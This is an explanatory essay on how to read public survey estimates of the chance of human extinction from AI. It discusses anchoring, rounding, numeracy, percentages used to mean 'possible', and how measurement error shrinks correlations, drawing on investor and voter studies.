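Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Critics could object that the follow-up survey anchored people on tiny probabilities. Defenders could reply that it taught people what tiny probabilities are, so their second answers better expressed what they thought.

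Karger demonstrated the defence on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that a person in the US will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that people rarely die from lightning now and that serious allergies are probably more common, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4.

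Anchoring alone would not explain this very well. It would have pulled her estimate up towards 1 in 300,000, but she went past that figure because she compared the two risks and decided that stings were more dangerous. Still, she is only one person, a podcast host thinking aloud, and she was comparing two common sorts of accident. Nobody can compare lightning and human extinction that way, and respondents who picked the lowest number on the list don't seem to have tried to. Karger expects that reference events across the whole range of probabilities will improve people's forecasts, but he says research has yet to establish this.

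Research on how people judge probability doesn't settle the direction of the error either. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, note that experiments have often found that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. If that applies here, 2% probably overstates a belief that extinction is very unlikely, and the reference events moved people in the right direction. But they also note that other experiments have found the opposite, with answers pushed towards the extremes.

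Another reason to doubt that the follow-up revealed what people really believe is that one in 30 million is a very confident estimate. Someone who means it literally thinks extinction from AI this century is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming US president. It's hard to see how anyone could be so sure about a technology that is still changing, and most of the respondents had presumably never looked into it. The peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. The 1 in 30 million figure therefore probably overstates the public's confidence that AI won't cause extinction, even if the 2% figure overstates its fear.

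### Where format made little difference

Response format doesn't always matter this much. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a pilot study in which people predicted the findings of three studies that the *Journal of Development Economics* had provisionally accepted before their results were known. The researchers randomly varied whether the reference values were small or large, whether people answered in raw units or standard deviations (a measure of spread), whether they typed an answer or moved a slider, and whether the slider covered a narrow or wide range. The forecasts were generally robust to these changes, except that wider sliders went with higher forecasts across the distribution of forecasts.

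This is evidence against the broad claim that people get their numbers from the question whatever the subject, but it is weaker evidence about AI extinction. Two sensible guesses about the result of a development programme might differ by a factor of two or three, whereas guesses about extinction can differ by a factor of millions, so a hint in the question can shift them much further. The exception is also relevant, because a slider from 0% to 100% is about as wide as a probability slider can be. If the same pattern holds for extinction, that slider will produce higher estimates than one that stops at 10%.

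### A shifted level with the order intact

On the strong version of this view, the level of public extinction estimates depends almost entirely on the question format. Even if that is right, the estimates could still predict policy views, as long as people's answers keep the same order from one format to another.

When the question format changed, respondents seem to have kept a rough sense of how much of the extinction danger comes from AI. In the institute's first survey, the median estimate for AI extinction was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause. In the follow-up it was 50%, even though both medians had fallen by a factor of more than half a million. This compares answers to two questions, however, and doesn't show whether the people who were most worried in the first survey were still the most worried in the second.

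The medians can't show this, because very different changes in individual answers can produce the same median. About half the respondents gave 2% or less for AI in the first survey, and about half gave 1 in 30 million or less in the follow-up. These could be the same people, in which case the more worried half might have repeated their first answers exactly and the median would still have fallen 600,000-fold.

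The seven invented people can illustrate how different changes to their estimates would affect the link with policy views. Their support for regulation stays the same in each case.

| What the new format does | Median estimate | Correlation with support | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original answers) | 5% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Divides every estimate by 600,000 | 1 in 12 million | 0.65 | 0.79 |
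| Sends the four lowest (Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev) to 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sends the two highest (Finn, Gita) to 1 in 30 million | 1% | −0.19 | −0.45 |

Dividing every estimate by 600,000 leaves both correlations unchanged, as dividing by ten did. When the four most sceptical people, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, all move to the bottom, the median falls even further, but the ordinary correlation barely changes because it depends mostly on Finn and Gita. The rank correlation drops more, from 0.79 to 0.67, because the four now give the same estimate, which no longer helps to explain why their support for regulation differs. This is the likely effect of respondents choosing the lowest number on a list.

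The last case is the worrying one because the link with policy views reverses, although the median only falls from 5% to 1%. Finn and Gita were the most worried people in the group and among the keenest on regulation, and now their estimates are the lowest. A pollster who saw only the median might attribute the fall to a different sample or a month with little AI news. A small shift in the median therefore doesn't prove that a format has kept respondents in the same order.

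The format's effect on the correlation between extinction estimates and policy views depends on whether it influences some people's answers more than others'. If people with low numeracy follow the reference events more closely than others, and also hold different views on regulation, the format adds a systematic error that could weaken the correlation, strengthen it or create one where none exists. The two opposite biases that Khaw and colleagues describe would have a similar effect if some people tend towards one and some towards the other, because people with the same belief would give different numbers.

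The direct way to test whether the format changes how people rank relative to one another is to have the same people answer in both formats and calculate the rank correlation between their two sets of answers. A correlation near 1 would mean that people ranked in nearly the same order both times, while one near 0 would mean that the two rankings were almost unrelated. The institute went back to the same sample, so if it can match each person's two answers, it could calculate this from data it already has.

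Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave 1,147 people seven surveys, five of them on forecasting. Some questions asked for the probability of an outcome, and others asked for a quantile, the value that a quantity has a stated chance of staying below. Each person answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped. The questions concerned ordinary quantities, not rare disasters, but the same design with percentages and "1 in X" would show how much the order of people's extinction estimates changes with the format. Giving each format twice to some respondents would also show how much the order changes when the question stays the same.

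## The view that a small percentage often means only "possible"

Ezra Karger suspects that people who give a low probability often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said they may not know the difference between 5% and one in a million. One explanation is that people say "1%" or "5%" to mean "it could happen" and "50%" to mean "I have no idea", rather than using the percentage as a number.

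If a small percentage often means only "possible", an extinction estimate works much like the phrases in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, and multiplying it by 8 billion lives gives a total that the person never had in mind. We also shouldn't expect the estimate to predict their view of regulation very well. Psychologists have good evidence that people use 50% in this way. The evidence for 1% and 5% is less direct and comes mostly from how people round their answers and react to medical risks.

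Many more people now have to interpret these figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when millions discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10%, 20% or far higher chance of catastrophe. Axios calls these odds chilling if taken at face value.

### Lina Khan's 15%

Karger illustrated the problem with Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. The interview appears to be from *Personalized GPTs Are Here*, the 10 November 2023 episode of The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, in which the hosts asked her how the Federal Trade Commission was regulating AI. A survey that recorded only her 15% would have ranked her as more worried than five of the seven invented people, while one that recorded only the word "optimist" would have placed her near the least worried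 end.

Karger concluded that very smart people can be miscalibrated about low probabilities, meaning their percentages don't match how often such things happen. But 15% may have seemed low to Khan in a conversation where others were saying 20% or 50%. We can't tell which explanation is right, because Karger was paraphrasing from memory and nobody seems to have asked Khan whether she meant about one chance in seven.

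Patients also treat numbers of this size as low. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, notes that patients often regard a risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* reports that people who had just learned their own risk of disease saw figures from 12% to 23% as rather low and no reason to worry, although they could recall the percentage correctly afterwards. This was partly because they relied more on how healthy they felt than on the number. Khan may similarly have been optimistic for reasons unrelated to her 15%.

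People also disagree about where "high" begins. In interviews for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public learned their ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer and said what risk they would consider high. Their answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. The most common was 10%, which seven people chose, and over half weren't clear why they had picked their number. One man was relieved by his result because it seemed low, then asked the interviewer, "is it a low number?" If people's thresholds for AI risk vary as much, two people who are equally worried could give estimates that differ by a factor of 120.

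The ambiguity of percentages is not a reason for pollsters to go back to words, which are more ambiguous still. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested the kind of scheme that some organisations use to give each phrase, such as "unlikely", a fixed range of percentages. Their 1,202 participants saw probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. With numbers, alone or alongside words, participants' understanding was closer to the official meaning, and they were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. However, they were interpreting somebody else's probability, which is easier than coming up with one for an event that has never happened.

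### Fifty-fifty

The best evidence that people use a number to stand for a phrase concerns 50%. In the 1990s, several surveys asked people how likely they thought certain fairly rare events were, such as dying from breast cancer, and suspiciously many answered 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies to find out why. The extra 50s appeared when people could write any number and disappeared when they had a scale with explicit response options. The researchers concluded that the open-ended question had led some people to write 50 for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea.

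A person who gives AI extinction a 50% chance may mean that they don't know, rather than that it is as likely as a coin landing heads. Bruine de Bruin and her co-authors, in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (2000), studied what makes the surplus of 50s from such answers larger or smaller. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (2002), looked at how analysts might redistribute the surplus, since anyone who used the raw answers in a decision would be treating "I don't know" as an estimate of 50%.

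In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Respondents with little education or low numeracy were more likely to answer 50% because they more often didn't know the chances.

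Bruine de Bruin and Carman also checked whether people's estimates of their chances of living or dying correlated with their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, as they should. The correlations were lower for answers that people had explained as "don't know". We would expect the same pattern with AI, where a "don't know" 50% would tell us little about whether somebody wants a pause. But researchers can't check answers about AI extinction against anything comparable to people's health.

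An exact-looking figure can also start as a rough guess. Carl Feynman, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gave his p(doom) as 43%. When another commenter mentioned that forecasters who use less rounded numbers tend to do better, he explained that he had started with "a very imprecise 50% based on feels". Every few weeks the news made him more or less worried, and he moved the figure a few points, at one time into the 70s and later down to 41%. He thinks the adjustments are easier to defend than the starting point. We can therefore learn little from the figure's level, but we can see from its changes when he became more worried.

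### From 50% to 5%

People have no common phrase for 5% as they do for 50%, so we can't assume the findings about 50% apply to small percentages. The case for reading 5% as "possible" depends more on how people round.

The Health and Retirement Study interviews older Americans every two years and asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, the chance of events in their own lives and in the economy. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the 2006 answers, with some people rounding much more than others. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended this to seven rounds of interviews from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. One question, about the chance of a US economic depression in the next ten years, comes fairly close to asking about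 a national catastrophe.

| Answer | Share of the 50,661 responses |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23.4% |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 22.8% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 17.0% |
| 0 or 100 | 14.8% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.3% |
| Any other multiple of 5 | 5.5% |
| Any other number | 1.2% |
| No answer | 6.9% |

Only about one response in 80 was not a multiple of 5, such as 3 or 62. Among the 53 questions, the share of answers near either end of the scale that weren't multiples of 5 was highest, at 7.1%, for the chance of paying more than $8,000 in medical bills in the next year.

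Rounding alone can't explain why somebody who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance would say 5%, though. Rounded to the nearest 5%, 3% becomes 5%, but 1% and one in a million both become 0. To answer 5%, people with those lower estimates have to reject 0, presumably because it sounds like "impossible", and then take the next number that comes to mind. This would also fit the June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, in which only about 13% of people said exactly zero.

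Another hint comes from a different question about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 US adults for the chance that AI systems already had experiences of their own, such as feeling pain. The public's median was 5% and its mean 16%, while AI researchers had a median of 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates also gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause. We would expect the same answer to such different questions if 5% were a stock reply for "unlikely, but I won't rule it out". This is weak evidence, because medians are usually round numbers anyway.

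Other findings suggest that many people choose small percentages with some care. Giustinelli and colleagues found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Someone who answers 30 or 40 percent for an ordinary event may well distinguish between 2 and 5 percent for an unlikely one. Rounding doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty, either. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked German households why they had rounded their probabilities for inflation, and only 14% said it was because they were uncertain. Most said they wanted to keep things simple or that the round number was what they expected. This finding may not apply to AI extinction, however, because households see prices every week and nobody has comparable experience of extinction.

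Researchers can analyse a rounded answer as a range of beliefs. Giustinelli and colleagues infer each person's rounding habits from their other answers. Somebody who has answered 5, 30, 60 and 85 seems to round to the nearest 5 near the ends of the scale and to the nearest 10 in the middle. Dev's 5% would then cover roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. If Ewa rounds to the nearest 10 everywhere, her 10% covers 5% to 15%, so we can't be sure that she thinks extinction more likely than Dev does. If a respondent's 5% stands for one in a million, their true belief will still be far outside the range. Giustinelli and colleagues accept that their ranges will miss some true beliefs, but they expect fewer mistakes than from taking answers at face value.

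These habits also persist. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven groups, from those who never answered to those who used finely graded numbers. Between interview rounds, 41% to 44% of people stayed in the same group, and about 80% either stayed or moved to a neighbouring one. So someone who says "5%" to mean "possible" this year is likely to do so again two years later. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less.

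### Why small chances might come out too big

People also overestimate small proportions when the question isn't about the future. For example, they consistently overestimate the share of the population that belongs to a minority group. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, summarise an explanation by Guay, Marghetis, Wong and Landy. According to this explanation, people who are unsure of the answer shift their estimate towards the size they would expect such groups to be in general, so they overestimate small groups.

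Suppose people do the same with probabilities, and someone who thinks extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but isn't sure, shifts their answer halfway towards 50%. The shift is easiest to calculate with odds. A 1 in 1,000 chance is odds of 1 to 999, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying the first odds by about 32 gives 1 to 32, and multiplying by 32 again gives 1 to 1, so the halfway point is about 1 to 32, or 3%. Shifting halfway also turns one in a million into 0.1% and 10% into 25%.

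All three answers are too high, but they are in the right order, so the shift wouldn't affect a rank correlation with policy views. The order can change if some people are surer than others. If a confident person who believes the chance is 1% says 1%, and an unsure person who believes it is 1 in 1,000 says 3%, the less worried person looks more worried.

Kardosh and Sklar think this explanation is incomplete. They argue that minorities seem more numerous than they are even before anyone asks for a number, because rare things attract attention and stick in the memory. Whether something similar happens with AI matters a great deal for policy views. If people inflate the risk only when they answer the survey, their opinion of regulation rests on a lower estimate that the survey doesn't measure. If films and headlines make extinction seem likelier than it otherwise would, people believe the inflated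 number and may well act on it.

Kardosh and Sklar also note that overestimating the size of minorities goes along with anti-immigrant sentiment and support for discriminatory policies. So badly wrong estimates can still correlate with policy views. The overestimates may not cause these views, since hostility could equally lead people to exaggerate a group's size.

### What low numeracy does to the answers

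Researchers measure numeracy with short quizzes. *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments* describes an eight-question version that 165 adults took. Two questions were multiple choice, and the other six required people to fill in the answer. A typical numeracy question gives the chance of winning a prize as 1 in 1,000 and asks what percentage of tickets win. The answer is 0.1%, and a person who can't work it out will also struggle to express a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction as a percentage.

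The quiz had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70, so it gives only a rough indication of any one person's ability. This statistic measures how consistent people's answers are across a test's questions, and it normally runs from 0 to 1.

Low numeracy seems to raise people's estimates of rare events in particular. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants judged how likely invented characters of different ages and medical histories were to die from the disease. More numerate participants saw less risk, especially for the smallest risks. But participants still ranked the characters in the same order as experts did, which supports the idea that people can tell which risks are bigger even when they judge the size of those risks poorly.

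That result is only partly reassuring for correlating extinction estimates with policy views. The COVID-19 study is about how one person orders several risks, but a correlation with policy views depends on how different people's estimates of the same risk are ordered. Ana and Ben may both rank pandemics above AI and AI above asteroids, yet Ana may put AI at 0.1% and Ben at 20% because Ben is worse with percentages.

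The way numbers are presented also affects well-educated people. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes a tendency to focus on the top number of a fraction and ignore the bottom one, so that 10 out of 100 seems different from 1 out of 10. It also notes that doctors often made mistakes with conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill, but did much better when given the same information as counts of people. An extinction estimate is hard to turn into counts because we can't observe 1,000 Earths and count how many survive.

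### Four people who all mean "possible"

Four more invented people illustrate the effect on the order of answers. Each has a definite belief about the chance of extinction and gives a pollster a percentage.

| Person | Belief | Rank of belief | Answer | Rank of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 in a million | 1 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Igor | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1% | 1 |
| Jonas | 1% | 3 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Kira | 10% | 4 | 10% | 4 |

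Hana answers 5% to mean that extinction is possible in the way that almost anything is possible. Igor wants to give a tiny probability, so he picks 1%, the smallest whole number above zero. Jonas rounds his estimate up to 5%, and only Kira reports exactly what she believes. Hana and Jonas tie for second and third place, so each gets a rank of 2.5.

If everyone's answer had matched their belief, the rank correlation between answers and beliefs would be 1. The ranks in the table give a correlation of 3 / √(5 × 4.5), or about 0.63.

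Hana's answer alone causes the drop. Igor's answer is ten times his belief and Jonas's is five times his, but if Hana had said 0%, the four answers would have been in perfect order, with a rank correlation of 1. The ordinary correlation on the raw percentages is 0.88 even with Hana's 5%, because Kira's high answer dominates it, as Gita's did among the seven.

Suppose the four want regulation in exact proportion to the rank of their beliefs, with Hana the least keen and Kira the keenest. Their policy views would then follow entirely from their beliefs, but a pollster would find a rank correlation of only 0.63 between their estimates and their support. Interviewing them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because Hana would still say 5% next month. She would look perfectly consistent, so the usual correction for random error would leave the correlation at 0.63.

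### Telling "possible" from "impossible"

Defenders of these surveys can reply that even if 5% means only "it could happen", that answer still separates people who think extinction by AI is possible from people who think it is impossible. If we add a fifth person, Leo, who believes it is impossible and answers 0%, the rank correlation between belief and answer rises from 0.63 to 0.82, because Leo ranks lowest on both.

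This distinction can reveal only a limited amount about policy views, because few people say zero. In the June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, about 13% did, and 59% of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If nobody who said zero agreed with the statement, the correlation between giving a figure above zero and agreeing would be 0.46, the highest it could be. The real correlation is surely lower.

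Zero isn't a clear answer either. If people can give only whole percentages, Igor's 1 in 1,000 rounds to 0, the same answer Leo gives because he thinks extinction is impossible. Someone might also type 0 to show that they find the question silly.

The reply is strongest for people like William Lawrence, who thought that "even a 5% chance" of certain disasters was too much. Moving from "impossible" to "possible" may be what changes their policy view, so a survey that records this shift captures what matters for them.

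### Explaining percentages before asking

Bruine de Bruin and Carman's follow-up question is the easiest remedy. After somebody gives an estimate, the pollster asks whether it was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. Researchers can then measure the link with policy views in each group. If some people give a small percentage to mean only "possible", the link should be stronger among those who said they had made an estimate. Manski and Molinari similarly recommended that surveys ask how much people had rounded and why. Pollsters might still miss Hana, though, because she has a firm view and only expresses it badly.

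Explicit response options got rid of the extra 50s, and they could help with small percentages if they went low enough. If the lowest option above zero were "less than 1%", Hana and Igor would both choose it, Jonas would choose 1% and Kira 10%, and the rank correlation between belief and answer would be 0.95. But some people pick the lowest option whatever it is, as Karger found with his lists of reference events.

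Interviewers can also teach people about probability first. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports on an Indian survey in which interviewers explained the basic ideas and gave some training questions before asking 467 people aged 45 or over about their chances of survival. Respondents answered by moving up to ten beans from a cup to a plate, and an empty plate meant that something certainly wouldn't happen. The module took five minutes on average. But each bean stood for 10%, so Hana, Igor and Jonas would each have to choose between "impossible" and a chance at least ten times as high as the one they believe in. Ten beans work for fairly common events, but a survey about extinction would need a way to show much smaller chances, such as one marked grain in a sack of rice.

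Test questions with known answers show whether respondents understand probabilities. *Touching beliefs* describes a touchscreen survey in which the average answer was 35% for drawing a ball, where the correct answer was 40%, and 46% for a student being a girl, where it was 50%. Everyone gave 0% to a river drying up. About 9% gave inconsistent answers about going to market in the next two days and the next two weeks. The averages are close to the correct answers, but none of the test questions had a correct answer between 0% and 40%, where most extinction estimates fall. A useful test for extinction estimates would ask about a lottery in which one ticket in 1,000 wins.

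Practice may also reduce rounding. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026), in *Rounding Up*, found that people rounded less the longer they had taken part in the Survey of Consumer Expectations. Among inexperienced respondents, rounding raised measured inflation expectations by nearly 7 percentage points. Most polls about AI extinction ask each person once, so nearly everyone is answering such a question for the first time.

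Researchers could also print words beside the numbers. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used a confidence scale from 0% to 100% that labelled 50% "somewhat confident" and 65% "moderately confident". A scale for extinction could put "almost impossible" next to one in a million and "very unlikely" next to 1 in 1,000, and Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that people would understand the combination better than words alone. Hana could then choose an answer other than 5%. Different labels might produce different numbers, so researchers would need to try more than one set.

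## The view that measurement error hides a real link

On this view, people's beliefs about extinction affect which laws they want, but noisy probability estimates hide the link. Ben, one of the seven invented people, put the chance of extinction at 1% in one interview and 20% in the next, although he hadn't changed his mind. If many respondents are like Ben, a pollster could find almost no correlation between extinction estimates and support for regulation, even if the link is strong.

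The statistics behind this view are sound, but unless we know how noisy the answers are, we can blame noise for any disappointing result. In research on investors, measurement error explained less than a sixth of the gap between the link that theory predicts and the one in the data, but in research on voters it seems to have explained most of the link's apparent weakness.

### Why random error shrinks a correlation

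On this view, each answer is a belief plus a random error. The belief is the average figure a person would give if an interviewer could ask them the same question many times and wipe the person's memory in between.

Measurement error moves some people's probability estimates up and others down, regardless of how much regulation they want, so in a large sample the errors cancel out in the numerator of the correlation formula. But they make the estimates more spread out, which increases the denominator and brings the correlation closer to zero.

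Suppose the variance of people's beliefs (the average squared distance from the mean) is 40, and the variance of their errors is 60. The answers then have a variance of 100, of which 40 is belief, so the reliability is 0.4. The correlation uses the square root of the variance, which has risen from 6.3 to 10. The observed correlation is therefore 63% of the true one, and 0.63 is the square root of 0.4. Error in the policy view has the same effect, so:

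observed r = true r × √(reliability of estimate × reliability of policy view)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction:

true r = observed r / √(reliability of estimate × reliability of policy view)

In *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, the psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) wanted researchers to express the correspondence between two things as a number, and worked out how to correct that number for measurement error. His formula met with much opposition. Spearman (1910) defended it, writing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well somebody measured two things as on the things themselves.

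Interviewing more people doesn't solve the problem, as Udny Yule pointed out in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. A poll of 100,000 people would only measure the shrunken correlation more precisely.

We can apply the correction to the seven people, assuming their support scores contain no error. Their estimates correlated with support at 0.65 in one interview and 0.47 a month later, an average of 0.56. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.81, which we use as their reliability. Dividing 0.56 by √0.81 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.62.

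Averaging each person's two estimates also reduces the error. Ben's average is 10.5% and Finn's is 11%, and the correlation between the averages and support is 0.59. That is higher than 0.56 because averaging cancels some of the error, and lower than 0.62 because two answers aren't enough to cancel all of it.

### Why a regression slope shrinks more

Researchers often report a regression slope instead of a correlation. Here the slope would be the number of points by which support for regulation rises with each extra percentage point in the estimate. Its formula has the same top as the correlation, but the bottom is the variance of the estimates, without a square root. So the slope shrinks by the full reliability:

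observed slope = true slope × reliability of estimate

Suppose support rises by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10 for every 10 percentage points in people's beliefs. If their estimates have a reliability of 0.4, the pollster will find a rise of only 0.4 points for every 10 percentage points in their answers. People who answer 50% tend to have erred upwards, so on average they believe something lower, and their support matches that lower belief.

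Measurement error in the policy view scatters people more widely around the line, which lowers the correlation but doesn't change the slope on average.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a pollster finds a correlation of 0.15 between extinction estimates and support for regulation. The estimates have a reliability of 0.4 and the policy views a reliability of 0.7. The true correlation is then:

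0.15 / √(0.4 × 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.53 = 0.28

Measurement error has hidden nearly half of the link. But a correlation of 0.28 is still closer to weak than to strong by the usual rule of thumb, and differences in belief would account for only about 8% of the variation in policy views.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the pollster found 0.15 only because of measurement error. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities would then have to be 0.15 / 0.6, or 0.25, so the product would be 0.0625. Dividing by 0.7, the reliability of the policy answers, gives a reliability of about 0.09 for the probability estimates. Roughly 91% of the variation in those estimates would be noise, and if the pollster asked everyone again, the two sets of estimates would hardly be related.

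| Reliability of the estimate | True correlation implied by an observed 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | about 1 |

The true correlation can be almost anything, depending on the reliability we assume, so anyone who says that error alone explains a weak correlation can always pick a reliability low enough to make the claim work. Using the weak correlation as proof of that low reliability would be circular. The claim needs separate evidence, such as the same people's answers to the same question on two occasions. If those answers correlated at 0.4, error alone could explain why a true correlation of 0.28 looked like 0.15, but not why a true correlation of 0.6 did.

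### Investors' forecasts and their shareholdings

Economists have a similar puzzle about the stock market. People who expect shares to do well hold more of them, but the difference is much smaller than theory predicts. The parallel is useful because researchers can compare investors' stated expectations with how they invest their own money.

In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (working paper 2019, revised 2020, journal version 2021), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard about the stock market and the economy. They collected 46,419 completed questionnaires between February 2017 and June 2020, and could match each person's answers to their actual portfolio. The average respondent held more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

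A client who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year held about 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. In a standard model, in which investors adjust their portfolios continuously and at no cost, the figure depends on how much they dislike risk and on how much share prices vary:

slope = 1 / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Share returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20% a year, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. With a realistic risk aversion of 4, the slope should be 1 / (4 × 0.04) = 6.25. With a risk aversion of 6, it should be about 4.2. The observed slope of 0.69 is between a sixth and a ninth of those predictions. In standard deviations, the link was 0.16, close to the 0.15 in the invented survey.

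Giglio and colleagues could check how much of the shortfall was due to measurement error because they had measured the same belief in two ways. Clients gave a single figure for the return they expected. They also divided 100% among five ranges of returns, from a loss of more than 30% to a gain of more than 40%, and the researchers calculated the average return those probabilities implied. The two measures correlated at only 0.49, although people gave both within a few minutes of each other.

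If both measures were equally noisy, each would have a reliability of 0.49, and dividing the raw slope of 0.69 by 0.49 would give a corrected slope of about 1.4. The researchers used a fuller method, which uses each measure to correct the other, and found a slope of 1.18. That is more than 70% higher than the raw slope but still far below 4.2.

Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares*, tried even more thoroughly to remove the error. They used three surveys of 4,414 Vanguard clients aged 55 or over. The clients gave the return they expected, the chance that the market would be higher in a year, and the chance that it would be at least 20% higher. A statistical model then separated each person's underlying belief from the noise in the three answers.

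Clients' answers contained a lot of error. In the model, beliefs about the expected return had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and errors in the answers had a standard deviation of about 8, so the reliability was roughly 36 / (36 + 64), or 0.36. With the raw answers, a client whose expected return was 1% higher than another's (6.06% instead of 6%, say) held 0.017% more in shares. With the corrected beliefs, the figure was 0.058%, more than three times as much. The standard model predicts 1%.

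| Study | Raw slope | Corrected slope | Slope in the standard model | Share of the gap that error explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giglio and colleagues | 0.69 | 1.18 | 4.2 to 6.25 | 9% to 14% |
| Ameriks and colleagues | 0.017 | 0.058 | 1 | 4% |

The slopes in the two rows are in different units, so only the last column is comparable. Ameriks and colleagues concluded that the rest of the gap was probably due to how people behave. Error alone could explain the gap only if about 1.7% of the variation in the raw answers reflected belief, but their model put that share at around a third. About 17% of the population they modelled expected share prices to fall but still held a substantial amount of shares. They may have been following the usual advice to buy and hold, or may not have got round to selling.

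Giglio and colleagues found direct evidence of such obstacles. The slope was 3.55 among clients who logged in often, traded a lot and were extremely confident in their forecasts, counting only accounts in which trading doesn't trigger a tax bill. Among everyone else it was 1.34. The 3.55 estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 6, because few people met all the conditions. Still, it suggests that the link is stronger when people pay attention to their portfolios and can easily act on their beliefs.

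Measurement error mattered in these studies, even though it explained little of the gap. Correcting for it multiplied one slope by 1.7 and the other by 3.4. A correlation changes only by the square root of the reliability, so the same corrections would multiply a correlation by about 1.3 and 1.8. That would raise the correlation of 0.15 in the invented survey to 0.20 or 0.28, before any correction for noise in the policy views.

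Clients also estimated the chance that shares would lose more than 30% within a year. The average answer was 5.3% and the median was 3%, while shares lost that much in 3.7% of years between 1927 and 2014. These estimates predicted how clients invested better than the variance they expected did. So small percentages in a survey can help predict what people do, although stock market crashes, unlike human extinction, have happened before.

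We can't calculate how much of the gap between predicted and observed correlations measurement error explains for extinction estimates, because no standard model predicts how strongly they should correlate with support for regulation. We can only ask how large the link would be after correcting for measurement error.

### Voters and averaged answers

Political scientists long believed that most voters had unstable and incoherent views on political issues, and that these views had little effect on how they voted. The evidence came largely from single survey questions. If voters say yes to more government spending one year and no the next, they seem to have no real opinion, and their answers won't predict their vote well either.

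*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) argued that measurement error caused much of the apparent instability in people's policy opinions and much of the apparent weakness of their link to votes. The paper averaged people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy or moral issues. The averages were far more stable over time than answers to single questions, and the stability grew as more questions were added. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did, and nearly as well as party identification, which is usually the strongest predictor.

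Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel while the belief stays the same. If one question has a reliability of R, the average of k equally good questions has a reliability of:

k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

With R at 0.4, an average of five questions has a reliability of 0.77, and an average of twenty has 0.93. In the invented survey, averaging five questions about extinction would raise the observed correlation from 0.15 to 0.21, and averaging twenty would raise it only to 0.23. To get to 0.28, the pollster would also have to average several questions about policy.

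There are two reasons to expect a survey about AI to resemble the voting study more than the investor studies. People can say they support a law without spending money or much time, whereas selling shares can mean a tax bill and hours of paperwork. People can also change their policy views immediately, as they can their votes.

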